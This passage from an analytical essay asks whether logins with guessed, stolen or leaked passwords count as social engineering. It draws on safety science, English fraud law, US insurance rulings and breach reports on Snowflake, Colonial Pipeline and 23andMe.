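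*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on why accidents happen, draws a more principled distinction, between active failures and latent conditions. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, summarises active failures as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a system. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. Reason's example is the operators at Chernobyl, who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. These decisions can turn out to be dangerous even if they were not mistakes.

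*Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the American health research agency AHRQ, calls latent errors "accidents waiting to happen". If a nurse programs a drug pump wrongly, that is an active failure. A hospital's use of several types of pump that work differently is a latent condition, because it makes the nurse's mistake more likely.

The technician's password reset was an active failure because he acted during the attack and the caller benefited at once. The company's lack of a rule for checking callers was a latent condition. A default credential is also a latent condition, since the manufacturer put the same password on every unit and it remains available to attackers until somebody changes it.

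Misconfigurations and bad passwords have features of both. An administrator who opens a storage folder to the public makes a slip at the keyboard, typical of an active failure, but the folder may stay open for months. Dana was also in direct contact with the system when she chose her password, but her choice did no harm for weeks, and a reused password may do none for years, until one of the sites leaks it. The company's demand for a new password every season resembles the hospital's mixture of pumps because it made a poor choice more likely.

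Lapses can be divided by whether they existed before the attacker arrived. Password reuse, default credentials and misconfigurations did, as did software flaws and missing updates, but the technician's lapse did not. This distinction is principled, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to count bad passwords as social engineering and exclude bugs.

Reason's distinction can't replace the influence test either, because he was explaining accidents, in which nobody is trying to cause the failure. A guard who falls asleep commits an active failure, but a thief who happens to walk past has not influenced him. Ebert (2023) observes in *Learning from safety science* that successful cyberattacks often combine deliberate acts with unintended failures, such as an employee not following a security policy. Classifying the employee's failure doesn't show whether the attacker caused it.

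Reason also did not identify a point at which to stop tracing causes. He thought that virtually all unsafe acts have a history that runs back in time and up through the organisation. According to a reference article from EBSCO, he later questioned the attention investigators were giving to conditions far removed from the accident. That is sensible advice for an investigator, but it does not settle which conditions are too remote to consider.

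### When bad habits are reasonable

The remaining way to limit the weakness test is to count only failures to take reasonable care. It is less clear that Dana failed by that standard.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, challenged the view that people choose bad passwords because they are "inherently careless". They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from employees of one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Users told them that the security rules caused much of the insecure behaviour. One employee wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Another blamed constant changes for "very simple choices that are easy to guess". Half the questionnaire respondents used linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3.

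Many users also didn't know what a secure password was, because nobody had told them. One thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. The security departments gave out as little information as possible, believing that secrecy made the systems safer, and then took the resulting passwords as evidence that users could not be trusted. Adams and Sasse found that most users did care about security when they saw a need for it.

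The study was small, and people explaining their own lapses have a motive to blame the rules. One of its better-known results is that half of the respondents reported writing passwords down, but according to a footnote the other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to everyone. Still, the complaint about forced changes has lasted. Twenty years later Weinert advised companies to drop both complexity rules and regular password changes, which he called "demonstrably harmful". The freight company had at least one of those rules, and Dana's password is what he would have expected it to produce.

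Herley goes further and argues that ignoring password advice is often rational. His test compares the cost of following a piece of advice with the harm that it prevents. If the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and being a victim costs H, then it is worth following only if

cost < Δp × H

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours recovering from it. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. To stop reusing passwords, Herley's typical user would have to remember nearly four times as many, and Herley thought this would reduce the risk only slightly. He also noted that American banks refunded most customers' fraud losses, so the money at stake was often not the user's own.

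Adams and Sasse thought that users' ignorance was a large part of the problem and wanted security departments to explain the threats. Herley instead thought that users judged the risks better than the experts did, and that the experts needed educating. Neither account supports the view that users are lazy.

Herley's general point about users' effort is stronger than his estimate of how much password reuse matters. He assumed that reuse mattered mainly when someone fell for a phishing email or when a dishonest employee stole passwords from a site. By 2019 Weinert was reporting that attackers used credential stuffing, which tries passwords from breached sites, to probe more than 20 million accounts a day on Microsoft's systems alone. The benefit of having different passwords is therefore probably larger than Herley allowed, and password managers have reduced the effort for people who use them.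 Herley agreed that strong passwords are better than weak ones and that it is better to have a different one for each account, but he objected that security experts exaggerated the benefits of such advice and didn't count the user's effort.

His calculation also doesn't fully apply to a workplace. If someone breaks into Dana's mailbox, her employer bears most of the loss, so a password that saves her trouble could be a sensible choice for her but a bad one for the company.

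"Weakness" can describe the password or the person who chose it. "Autumn2026!" is a weak password whatever Dana's reasons for choosing it, which is all the attacker needs. The weakness test, however, concerns a person's lack of care. If the standard is reasonable care, and Dana responded reasonably to the rules she was given, her conduct doesn't satisfy the test. The attack would then count as social engineering only because whoever set the rules carelessly failed to block common passwords, a management failing much like putting off a software update.

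## Whether logging in as someone else deceives anyone

Someone could accept that guessing Dana's password did nothing to Dana and still object that the attacker lied. Entering her username and password amounts to claiming to be her, and the claim was false. The woman who phoned the help desk made the same false claim aloud. If impersonating Dana to a technician is social engineering, it seems arbitrary to exclude impersonating her to a login page.

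The objection is right that the attacker made a false claim, because logging in implies at least that the user has permission to be there. With a factory login such as "admin", there may be no particular person to impersonate, but the implied claim of permission is still false. However, the deception test requires a person to hold a false belief, and someone can make a false claim without anybody else believing it, as when a forged letter gets lost in the post.

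The attacker could have deceived the login system, Dana or her employer.

### The machine and the account holder

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, said in *Fraud* (2002) that nobody can deceive a machine, because a machine "has no mind" and so can't believe that anything is true or false.

It is hard to find a false belief in the mail server, even if, as some philosophers would allow, a sufficiently complex machine has beliefs. The server checked whether the password matched the one on record for Dana's account, and correctly found that it did. The company went wrong by treating a matching password as good evidence of who is typing, when sometimes it isn't.

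Dana, who was asleep, presumably believed that nobody else was reading her email. The attacker made that belief false by changing the facts, not by getting her to believe something. A thief who takes a car in the night also makes its owner wrong about where it is, but nobody would say that the thief had deceived the owner. The Law Commission made a similar point about swindlers who abuse a position of trust. When a victim is told nothing and never considers the question, it wrote, it is "impossible to describe such a person as deceived".

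### How English law met the problem

This question mattered in practice in English law before 2007, when there were eight offences of obtaining something by deception and prosecutors had to show that the defendant had induced a false belief in somebody's mind. *Davies v Flackett*, a 1973 case about a driver who left an automatic car park without paying, became the usual reference for the view that one cannot deceive a machine. It was never very strong authority, since a published summary of the case adds that this view might not hold for the Theft Acts, which contained the deception offences.

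The view left a gap in the law. Prosecutors could usually charge theft if a person lied to a machine and got property, but if he got a service, there might be no offence at all. The Law Commission's example was a person who uses somebody else's card details, without permission, to pay an internet provider through its website. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the government also wanted reform because the existing offence did not cover someone who gave false details to get paid-for data from the internet.

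In *Regina v Gold and Schifreen* (1987), prosecutors argued that two men had committed forgery by using other people's passwords to log in to Prestel, an online information service run by British Telecom. The men had read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and run up charges on other people's accounts. They were convicted, but the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions because forgery law didn't cover the kind of details they had entered. Three years later, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act, which made unauthorised access an offence whether or not anyone was deceived.

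A later ruling under the same Act shows how a computer can record something false without believing it. According to LCCSA's *Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton* (2002), a summary from a London solicitors' association, the court held that making a computer record information as coming from A when it came from B affects the reliability of that information. Likewise, the freight company's mail server recorded that Dana logged in at three in the morning, when it was actually the attacker. If a security analyst reads the entry the next day and concludes that Dana was working late, the attacker has caused a false belief. That belief may help him keep his access to the mailbox, but it came too late to help him get in.

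The courts also had trouble with cases where a person accepted a payment card without giving it much thought. Shops accept cards because the issuer guarantees the money, so a shop assistant has little reason to wonder whether a customer is entitled to use one. In two cases the House of Lords nevertheless found deception, reasoning that presenting a card implies authority to use it and that an honest merchant who knew the truth would have refused. The Law Commission reported that many people thought this artificial. It also noted the awkward result that courts had to acquit a defendant if the shop assistant testified that he would have taken the card anyway.

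The reasoning in the card cases doesn't extend to Dana's employer. In those cases a shop assistant saw the card and accepted it, whereas no one at the freight company saw anything. The company would have refused the login had it known who was typing, but almost any burglary victim would also have acted differently had they known.

### The Holmes case

An extradition case from 2004 involves both kinds of impersonation. According to the Law Gazette's *Criminal*, a set of law reports, Holmes worked for a German bank and allegedly sent more than $15 million of its money to an account in Amsterdam, using two colleagues' passwords to hide his part in it. The receiving bank credited the money only provisionally, but lifted the restriction after he allegedly sent three messages confirming that the transfer was authorised.

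Germany wanted Holmes extradited, and the English court had to decide whether his conduct would have been an offence in England. Holmes argued that it would not, because he could have deceived only a computer. The court did not regard *Davies v Flackett* as settling whether a machine can be deceived. It assumed that English law did not recognise such deception, but still ruled against Holmes because the three messages had deceived human beings.

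At both stages, Holmes claimed an authority he did not have and the same money was at stake, but only the second stage involved a person who read the claim, believed it and acted on it. Under the deception test, the three messages were therefore social engineering, but the use of the passwords was not.

### What the Fraud Act settles

Parliament replaced the deception offences with the Fraud Act 2006, which came into force on 15 January 2007 and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of making a gain or causing a loss. The gain or loss need not happen, and nobody has to believe the representation. The official *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of someone who misuses a credit card in a shop.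 He falsely represents that he has authority to use the card, and it is "immaterial" whether the merchant is deceived.

Under section 2(5), a representation "may be regarded as made" if somebody submits it to equipment that receives, passes on or responds to messages, whether or not a person is involved. The notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine, which is very similar to typing a password into a login page.

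This subsection covers when somebody *makes* a representation. It does not attribute a belief to the machine, and it didn't need to, because the new offence no longer depends on what anyone believes. It is therefore weak support for the claim that password spraying deceives people, even though Parliament seems to have decided that one can lie to a machine. The drafters also chose the cautious word "regarded". The notes acknowledge doubt about whether a false statement that reaches only software is really a representation, and explain that the drafters used general terms because they thought it artificial to treat modern technology differently from a postal system. The Law Commission had thought that no such provision was necessary.

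Some intrusions also fall outside the Act. It limits "gain" and "loss" to money and other property, and English courts have held that confidential information is not property for the purposes of theft. A stranger who guesses Dana's password out of curiosity and reads her email has therefore probably committed no fraud, though he has committed the separate offence of unauthorised access. If he guesses the same password to look for an invoice to divert, he may well have committed both offences, because he then intends to gain money or cause its loss.

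The Act seems to have worked as criminal law. The UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) judged it an effective tool that could cope with rapidly developing technology. It works because prosecutors no longer have to prove that anyone was deceived, but the definition of social engineering still depends on whether someone was.

### Whether the company is deceived through its machine

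A better version of the objection starts with the freight company, which decided to admit only its own staff and set up a login page to carry out that decision. When the page let the attacker in, one could say the company took him for Dana, just as a company "believes" what its receptionist believes.

An English civil case lends this some support. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes a discount scheme that the carmaker Renault ran for airline pilots and their families. The dealer Fleetpro placed 217 orders under the scheme, but only three came from people who qualified. Fleetpro marked each order with the pilots' code and emailed it to a Renault executive, whose assistant typed it into the company's computer. Renault sued for deceit. Judge Seymour saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation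 to a machine acting for the claimant, if the claimant has set it up to process true and false information differently.

A login page fits that description. It processes the right password in one way and the wrong one in another, and it acts for the company. Still, the ruling is weaker support than it looks. The judge was deciding whether Renault could sue over the lie, and for that purpose it is sensible to stop a dealer from escaping because the carmaker had automated its order desk. He also thought that two Renault employees either understood what was going on or had shut their eyes to it. So a court could find that Fleetpro had made a misrepresentation to Renault even though the people best placed to notice may not have been fooled. (Renault lost in the end, because it had made a profit on every car.)

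If a company counts as believing whatever its machines process, the deception test also stops separating attacks on people from attacks on software. Many technical attacks feed a machine something false. An attacker may forge a session token, or send a server a request that falsely appears to come from another server inside the company. On this view, both attacks deceive the company and so count as social engineering, even though no employee was involved. Someone can accept that result, but they will then need another term for attacks that deceive a person, such as a call that tricks the help desk.

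Renault's order desk shows where the line is hard to draw in practice. An executive printed the emailed orders and an assistant typed them in, and the judge described the assistant as the last human brain in contact with the claim. If she believed the claim, she was deceived in the ordinary way before the computer was involved. If she typed in the codes without considering whether they were true, she was closer to the shop assistant with the payment card. In many companies, a person approves unusual logins or new devices with about as little thought, and whether an attacker deceived that person is a question of fact that can't be settled from the login records.

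### When insurers have to draw the line

American courts have met a related problem in disputes over crime insurance, which covers businesses against theft and fraud. Many policies have a clause on "computer fraud". When fraudsters pose as somebody else and email an employee to ask for a payment, the company claims under that clause, and the insurer may reply that nobody attacked a computer. *Federal Courts of Appeals Clarify Scope of Computer Fraud Coverage* (2018), a briefing in which the law firm Covington welcomed two decisions that July in favour of policyholders, reports that such refusals had become common.

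The first concerned Medidata, a company that provides software for clinical trials. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's ruling in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), Alicia Evans, who worked in accounts payable, received an email in September 2014 that appeared to come from the company's president. It told her about a confidential acquisition and asked her to help a lawyer called Michael Meyer, who phoned the same day to demand a wire transfer. Before paying, Evans asked for an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues. A second false email then went to Evans and both colleagues. She entered the payment, they approved it, and $4,770,226 left the company's account.

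Two days later Meyer asked for more. One of the approvers noticed an odd address in the "Reply To" field, and Evans uncovered the fraud by writing to the real president.

Medidata's policy covered direct losses from computer fraud, including a "fraudulently induced transfer" that resulted from fraudulently entering or changing data in a computer system. Federal, the insurer, argued that neither had happened. It said the message had entered the system with permission because anyone could send an email to Evans's inbox. Medidata answered that the emails contained code that hid the sender's real address and displayed the president's, and that Gmail then automatically added the president's name and picture.

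The courts agreed with Medidata. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that no hacking had occurred but found that the fraudsters had "manipulated Medidata's email system". It also rejected the argument that the loss came from the employees' own actions. The employees made the transfer because they thought the company's president wanted it, so their role did not break the chain of causation. The award, with interest, came to $5,841,787.37. The law firm Hunton reported that the court refused the insurer's request to reconsider.

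The ruling's reach is limited. It was a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts, and a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit's Crime Policy Covers 'Spoofed' Wire Transfer* (2018) thought its impact might be small because the facts and wording were unusual. The ruling also depends on the code that disguised Meyer's address. If Meyer had used an address that merely resembled the president's, Evans might have been just as deceived, but Medidata would have had a weaker claim that anybody had changed its data.

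The policy wording was broader in American Tooling Center v Travelers, decided the same month. American Tooling, a Michigan manufacturer, owed money to a supplier in China. A fraudster posing as the supplier emailed new bank details, and the company sent about $834,000 to the wrong accounts. Its policy defined computer fraud as the "use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. Travelers argued that this meant something like hacking. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed, since the fraudster had used a computer to send the emails and the emails had caused the transfer, and it noted that Travelers could have written a narrower clause.

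The disputes continued after these decisions. Foggan and Corrao (2018), in *Can Human Error Really Constitute Insured Computer Fraud*, described the appeals courts as split and expected more litigation.

Insurers could also write narrower clauses, as in SJ Computers v Travelers (2022). SJ Computers, a Minnesota company, paid nearly $600,000 to fraudsters who posed as a supplier and sent it invoices with changed bank details. Its policy covered computer fraud up to $1 million, but that clause excluded payments an employee entered because of a fraudulent instruction. A separate clause covered "social engineering fraud", in which an impostor misleads an employee, up to $100,000. The company argued for the higher limit, but a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed its case because the policy treated the two kinds of fraud as mutually exclusive and this was plainly social engineering fraud.

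### The same loss under three wordings

Suppose the freight company loses $400,000 (an invented figure). In one version, an attacker uses Dana's stolen password to log in to the company's online banking and sends the money himself. In the other, he emails Dana, posing as a haulier whose bank details have changed, and she pays him. In both versions, the company's insurance has no excess, and its limit is above $400,000 unless the table shows otherwise.

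| Policy wording | Attacker pays himself with a stolen password | Dana pays after a false email |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent entry or change of data, as in Medidata | Probably $400,000 | $400,000 if the email altered what the company's system displayed; otherwise doubtful |
| Use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer, as in American Tooling | $400,000 | $400,000, on the Sixth Circuit's reading |
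| Separate clauses and limits, as in SJ Computers | $400,000 | $100,000 |

Under the third wording, a company that loses its money through a deceived employee bears $300,000 of the loss itself. The stolen password is the easier case under every wording. Medidata's policy had another clause that fits it closely, covering fraudulent payment instructions sent to a bank without the company's "knowledge or consent". The trial judge also applied that clause to the false emails, reasoning that consent obtained by a trick doesn't count, but the appeals court did not decide the point.

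A mixed case would be harder. Suppose the attacker uses the stolen password to log in to Dana's email account and asks a colleague from there to make the payment. He has broken into a computer system, which sounds like computer fraud, but the colleague sends the money because she believes Dana asked for it. Under wording like SJ Computers', the insurer would probably argue that the colleague was deceived and offer $100,000. The company would point to the break-in, and a court would have to read the definitions closely.

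### What the rulings can lend to the definition

The insurance cases are poor evidence about what social engineering is, because the courts were applying definitions in contracts. The Medidata fraud easily passes the deception test, since three people believed they were obeying their president. The court still found computer fraud, and nothing in the contract prevented a fraud on a computer from also being a fraud on a person. In SJ Computers, computer fraud and social engineering fraud excluded each other because Travelers had written its policy that way.

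The new clause is better evidence than the rulings. Insurers who wanted to charge for the two risks separately needed a boundary they could apply to a claim, and in SJ Computers' policy they based it on whether an impostor had misled an employee. This is close to the deception test but narrower, since it excludes cases where an employee paid because of a threat. The weakness test would have been useless for separating the two risks, since nearly every claim would pass it.

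The English cases are more helpful, because the judges in Holmes had to decide whether anyone had been deceived and had no contract to settle the question. They considered the passwords and the messages separately and looked for a person who had believed something false. The Fraud Act later allowed a conviction without such a person, but only by changing the offence. The original objection may reflect a worry that denying any deception lets the attacker off lightly. But under the Act, a person who logs in to the company's bank as Dana in order to steal from it makes a dishonest representation and commits fraud, whether or not anyone believes him.

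## Stolen and leaked passwords

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may have had no part in stealing it. Suppose that Marek, a contractor who maintains the freight company's booking system, downloaded a pirated photo editor in 2023. It contained an infostealer, which copied every password saved in his browser, including the one for the booking system. The company makes its employees change their passwords but forgot about its contractors. In 2026 a stranger finds Marek's password in an old file of stolen logins, tries it and gets in.

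The stranger deceived nobody, but had a password to try only because whoever disguised the infostealer as a photo editor had deceived Marek. The intrusion was social engineering if one considers everything that led to the login, but not if one considers only what the stranger did.

### Where the passwords come from

According to Verizon, it is "often unknown" how intruders obtained the credentials they use. Its 2026 report mentions phishing, infostealers and earlier breaches as possible sources. Only some of these involve deceiving a person.

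A thief can steal a website's database of usernames and passwords without deceiving anyone, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the website's software. If the thief gets in by phishing an administrator, the administrator is deceived, but the people whose passwords are in the database are not. One break-in can also supply the passwords for many more. Verizon found credentials among the stolen data in 28% of breaches.

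Phishing for a password deceives its owner. Poremba (2025), in *Credential theft prevention and protection*, an article that Verizon paid for, writes that criminals wait "just as often" as they use a stolen password immediately, though she gives no data for this. A delay alone doesn't change the result of the deception test. If the person who phished Dana in March logs in as her in June, he is still relying on his own lie. The test is harder to apply when the phisher passes the password to someone else.

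Infostealers usually reach victims through deception too. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), a study of the trade in stolen access, lists phishing emails, pirated software, game cheats, browser extensions and cryptocurrency programs among the most common routes. It also reports that developers rent out infostealers by subscription, so the person who tricked Marek probably didn't write the infostealer.

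*Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the tricks. Ruellan works for Flare, a company that monitors criminal websites, and she analysed 53,896 infostealer "logs" from the summer of 2025. A log is the data an infostealer takes from one computer. It often includes browsing history and a list of files, which can show what the victim had just downloaded. Ruellan used a language model to extract a short description of the bait from each log, such as "Adobe Photoshop CC 2024 crack multilingual". The bait imitated or promised to unlock 9,309 products, but ten, including Grand Theft Auto, Roblox and Adobe's software, accounted for 34% of the infections. Many victims also received instructions to turn off their security software so that the download would "work".

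Someone who downloads a pirated photo editor knows he shouldn't, but he still believes it is a photo editor. He installs the infostealer because of that false belief, so the infection passes the deception test. It also passes the influence and weakness tests.

Ruellan writes that infostealers spread mainly through social engineering rather than software flaws. Her data can't establish how large the majority is, because her method sorts infections by their bait and so is badly suited to counting infections that had no bait. An infection can happen without the victim being deceived. The *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) from Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, notes that a compromised website can install an infostealer automatically, sometimes by exploiting a flaw in the visitor's browser.

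The person tricked into installing an infostealer may not be the person whose password it steals. Mandiant warns that browsers can copy saved passwords from a work computer to a home one. If Marek's son had downloaded a game cheat containing an infostealer on the family computer, it could have taken Marek's work password even though Marek had never typed it there.

Some credentials belong to programs rather than people. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of the following year's investigations, describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, stole keys that programs use to log in to one another, and used them to get into the systems of the suppliers' customers.

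| Where the credential came from | Did anyone deceive a person to get it? |
|---|---|
| A database stolen through a software flaw | No |
| A database stolen with an administrator's phished password | Yes, but not the people listed in it |
| A phishing message to the account's owner | Yes |
| An infostealer disguised as another program | Yes, though perhaps somebody else who used the computer |
| An infostealer that a website installed automatically | Not necessarily |
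| A purchase from a broker | Not through the purchase itself. It depends on how the broker got it |

### Brokers, and how long a password keeps

Access brokers sell access to organisations that somebody has already broken into. Verizon examined their offers and found that access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700, and through an administrator's account about $1,300. Of the offers whose type was known, 44% were for a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach a company's internal systems from outside.

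The buyer doesn't have to deceive anyone to get what he pays for, although the broker may have. Some brokers don't deceive anyone either. Verizon also found offers based on two well-known sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Most of these offers were made two or three years after the flaws became public.

Criminals share many logs for free, more than 110 million in the past five years according to Ruellan. Mandiant points out that this keeps the passwords available indefinitely, and that an intruder can search the logs for a particular company or type of account. An intruder targeting the freight company could therefore find Marek's password without having heard of him.

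At the other extreme, the intrusion can follow the deception almost immediately. Kutscher describes groups that gain a first foothold and then hand it to a different group, which may install ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The first group often uses malicious adverts or ClickFix, in which a web page pretends to check that the visitor is human and tells them to paste a command into their computer. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as part of the original infection.

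To find out how often ransomware follows a leak, Verizon compared a list of ransomware victims with records of infostealer infections and other credential leaks. It found no leak within the year for 27% of the victims. Half of the others, or about 37% of all the victims, had one in the 95 days before the criminals published the victim's name.

This finding suggests, but doesn't show, that the criminals used the leaked passwords. They usually publish a victim's name some time after breaking in, so a few of the leaks may have come too late to help them. (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, a press summary, counts the 95 days back from the attack itself, which hides this problem.) Leaks are also common, with a median of seven a year for small organisations in Verizon's data and about 20 for larger ones. If a company's seven leaks fell at random over a year, the chance of at least one in any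 given 95 days would be 1 − (270/365)⁷, or about 88%. Real leaks probably come in clusters, so this is not a prediction of what Verizon should have found. But many companies could report a recent leak even when nobody was attacking them, and Verizon doesn't compare the victims with companies that escaped ransomware.

### The whole chain or the intruder's own act

Whether Marek's case involves social engineering depends on which steps one considers. Somebody got his password by deceiving him, so the case as a whole does. The stranger's part doesn't, because he only had to find the password and type it in.

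The whole chain matters to someone asking how much crime depends on deception, or where a particular theft could have been prevented. If Marek had known that pirated software often contains infostealers, he might not have downloaded it, and the stranger would have found nothing in 2026. A government deciding whether to fund a public campaign about pirated software would want to count cases like his.

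The intruder's own act shows what an intruder must be able to do. The stranger didn't need to write a convincing email, keep up a false identity on the phone or know anything about Marek. Describing the break-in by that act is also more useful to a company that wants to stop the next login. By 2026, training couldn't have undone the 2023 download, but a new password or MFA would have kept the stranger out.

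If people could no longer be deceived by downloads or emails, thieves would get fewer new passwords, though they could still get some by exploiting software flaws. Stolen passwords already in circulation would keep working until somebody changed them. Intrusions with stolen passwords therefore depend on deception much more in the long run than on any given day.

The deception test, as worded, doesn't settle which description to use. It depends on whether "the attacker" caused a false belief, and it is clear who the attacker is only when one person does everything. When several people are involved, it seems reasonable to treat those who act together as one attacker. The groups in Kutscher's account pass on access within seconds and prepare each other's tools, so the first group's deception is also part of the second group's attack. The same applies to somebody who hires a broker to phish Dana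 in particular. But the stranger had no arrangement with the person who tricked Marek, and may not know that the trick took place.

Criminals who cooperate can't avoid the label of social engineering by dividing up the work, because they count as one attacker. Buying a stolen password from a broker without any prior arrangement is not social engineering, even though the money rewards past deception and encourages more of it. Similarly, someone who buys a stolen bicycle encourages theft and can be punished for buying it, but he didn't steal the bicycle.

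Judging by the whole chain is also difficult because chains can be very long. A thief might have stolen a database using an administrator's password captured by an infostealer. The infostealer might have arrived through a website that someone else had taken over by phishing its owner. A sensible limit would be to count only deceptions without which the intruder would not have had the credential. Even then, investigators often can't trace the credential back at all.

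The narrower approach has a milder version of this problem. The freight company's records would show that someone entered Marek's password from an unfamiliar address, but not whether the intruder had found it in a log or phished it himself the day before. An investigator needs some of the password's history under either approach, but it is usually easier to find out whether this intruder tricked anyone than whether anyone ever did.

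### Snowflake: passwords dating back to 2020

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. From April 2024, a criminal group that Mandiant calls UNC5537 logged in to the accounts of many Snowflake customers, downloaded their data, tried to extort money from them and offered the data for sale. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 customers who were *potentially* exposed, so the number that lost data may be lower than the headline suggests.

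The group used customers' passwords, which infostealers had mostly taken from the work or personal computers of people who used Snowflake for their jobs. Mandiant found no evidence that the group had broken into Snowflake's own systems. It identified six kinds of infostealer. The oldest infection it linked to a password the group used dated from November 2020, more than three years before the thefts.

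The old passwords worked because nobody had changed them and the affected accounts did not have MFA. Mandiant concluded that the group's method wasn't particularly new or sophisticated, and attributed the scale of the damage to the growing market in stolen logins.

At least some of the password thefts probably involved social engineering, if we count how the computers were infected. In several investigations, Mandiant traced the infection to a contractor's computer that the contractor also used for gaming and downloading pirated software, the habits that Ruellan's bait exploits. But Mandiant doesn't report which download infected each computer, and the infostealers could have come from somewhere else, so it is unclear how many cases involved social engineering.

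According to Mandiant's account, the group itself used no social engineering to get in. The extortion put pressure on people, so it would pass the influence test, but it came after the group already had the data.

Mandiant recommends changing passwords regularly to shorten the useful life of stolen credentials, and in this case a single change since 2020 would have made the oldest passwords useless. Weinert, however, called forced changes harmful because they lead people to choose passwords like Dana's. Both can be right, since a forced change protects against an old theft but makes the next password easier to guess. MFA avoids this tradeoff, but infostealers also copy session tokens, so Mandiant recommends making those expire too.

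### Colonial Pipeline: a password of unknown origin

In 2021 a ransomware attack interrupted supply from Colonial Pipeline, which provides roughly 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The attackers had entered the company's network on 29 April through a VPN account, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*.

Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that June that the VPN was a "legacy" system that the company had not intended to be in use. The VPN required only a password, although Colonial normally also required a code from a security token for remote access. *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline*, the committee's transcript of part of the hearing, quotes him insisting that the password was complicated and not "a Colonial123 type of password",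 and saying that Mandiant was still trying to determine how the attackers had obtained it. WaterISAC (2021), an American security body for water utilities, relayed a press report that the password was stolen and that the account was dormant.

If Blount was right that the password was complicated, the attackers are unlikely to have guessed it. They could still have phished it or copied it with an infostealer, since complexity makes neither harder. Complexity may even make reuse more likely. *How to end password reuse on the web* (2018) notes that people who have to meet strict password rules cope by using the same strong password on several websites. Somebody at Colonial could have done that, and one of the other sites could have leaked the password.

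Blount's evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the attack meets the deception test, on either view of the chain. If the attackers phished an employee for the password, the attack was social engineering on both views. If they bought a password that someone else had phished, it was social engineering only on the whole-chain view. If the password came from a database stolen through a software flaw, the attack was not social engineering on either view. The known part of the story begins with a login, but that is not enough to make the attack an example of an intrusion without deception.

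By the weakness test, Colonial clearly should have shut down the old VPN or added MFA. Either would probably have stopped this login. Fortune (2021) reported that Colonial now requires MFA.

### How credential stuffing adds up

How many accounts an attacker opens with a list of leaked usernames and passwords depends mainly on three numbers:

accounts opened = pairs on the list × share of owners with an account at the target × share of those who reused the password there

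The size of the list is usually the easiest to find out. The overlap between the two services depends on what they are, since far more people have an account with a large email provider than with a local gym.

Reuse is hard to measure, but the estimates mentioned earlier give a rough range for the chance that a leaked password opens any given other account of the same user. Herley's typical user had 25 accounts and used each password at 3.9 of them. If the password for one account leaks, it opens about 2.9 of the other 24, or 12%. A high estimate is 62%, the share of users who, according to Weinert, admit to reuse. That is probably too high, because someone who reuses a few passwords doesn't use the same one everywhere.

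The table applies both rates to a list of one million pairs. The overlaps of 1% and 10% are invented.

| Owners with an account at the target | Accounts opened at 12% reuse | Accounts opened at 62% reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (10,000 people) | 1,200, or 0.12% of the list | 6,200, or 0.62% of the list |
| 10% (100,000 people) | 12,000, or 1.2% of the list | 62,000, or 6.2% of the list |

These are not measured success rates, and the rates that security companies publish may not be reliable either. *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts* (2019) warns that companies selling defences against stuffing may exaggerate its risks or costs. The table also ignores MFA, blocked attempts and passwords changed since the leak, all of which would lower the totals.

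Warning people about leaked passwords probably helps less than one would hope. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025) summarises an experiment with a browser extension that warned people when their passwords appeared in known breaches. Only 26% of those warned changed the password. If every owner on the list had been warned and responded at that rate, the number of accounts in the table would have fallen from 12,000 to about 8,900.

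Even the lowest rate in the table is enough for the attacker, because a program makes the attempts and each failure takes almost no effort. *How to end password reuse on the web* reports that in November 2017 credential abuse accounted for 3.6 billion of the 8.3 billion login attempts that passed through Akamai, a company that delivers web traffic for other businesses. That figure is old and counts attempts, not successes, but it gives an idea of how little failure deters attackers.

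Websites can't block everyone who tries several passwords without also blocking honest users. People who forget which password they used often try their usual few in turn, which can look much like an attack.

### 23andMe: nearly 700 people for each account

In 2023 an attacker used credential stuffing to enter 14,601 customer accounts at 23andMe, a consumer genetic testing company, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). SCL's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025) reports that the logins came from earlier, unrelated breaches. At the success rates in the table, opening that many accounts would have taken between about 235,000 and 12 million username and password pairs.

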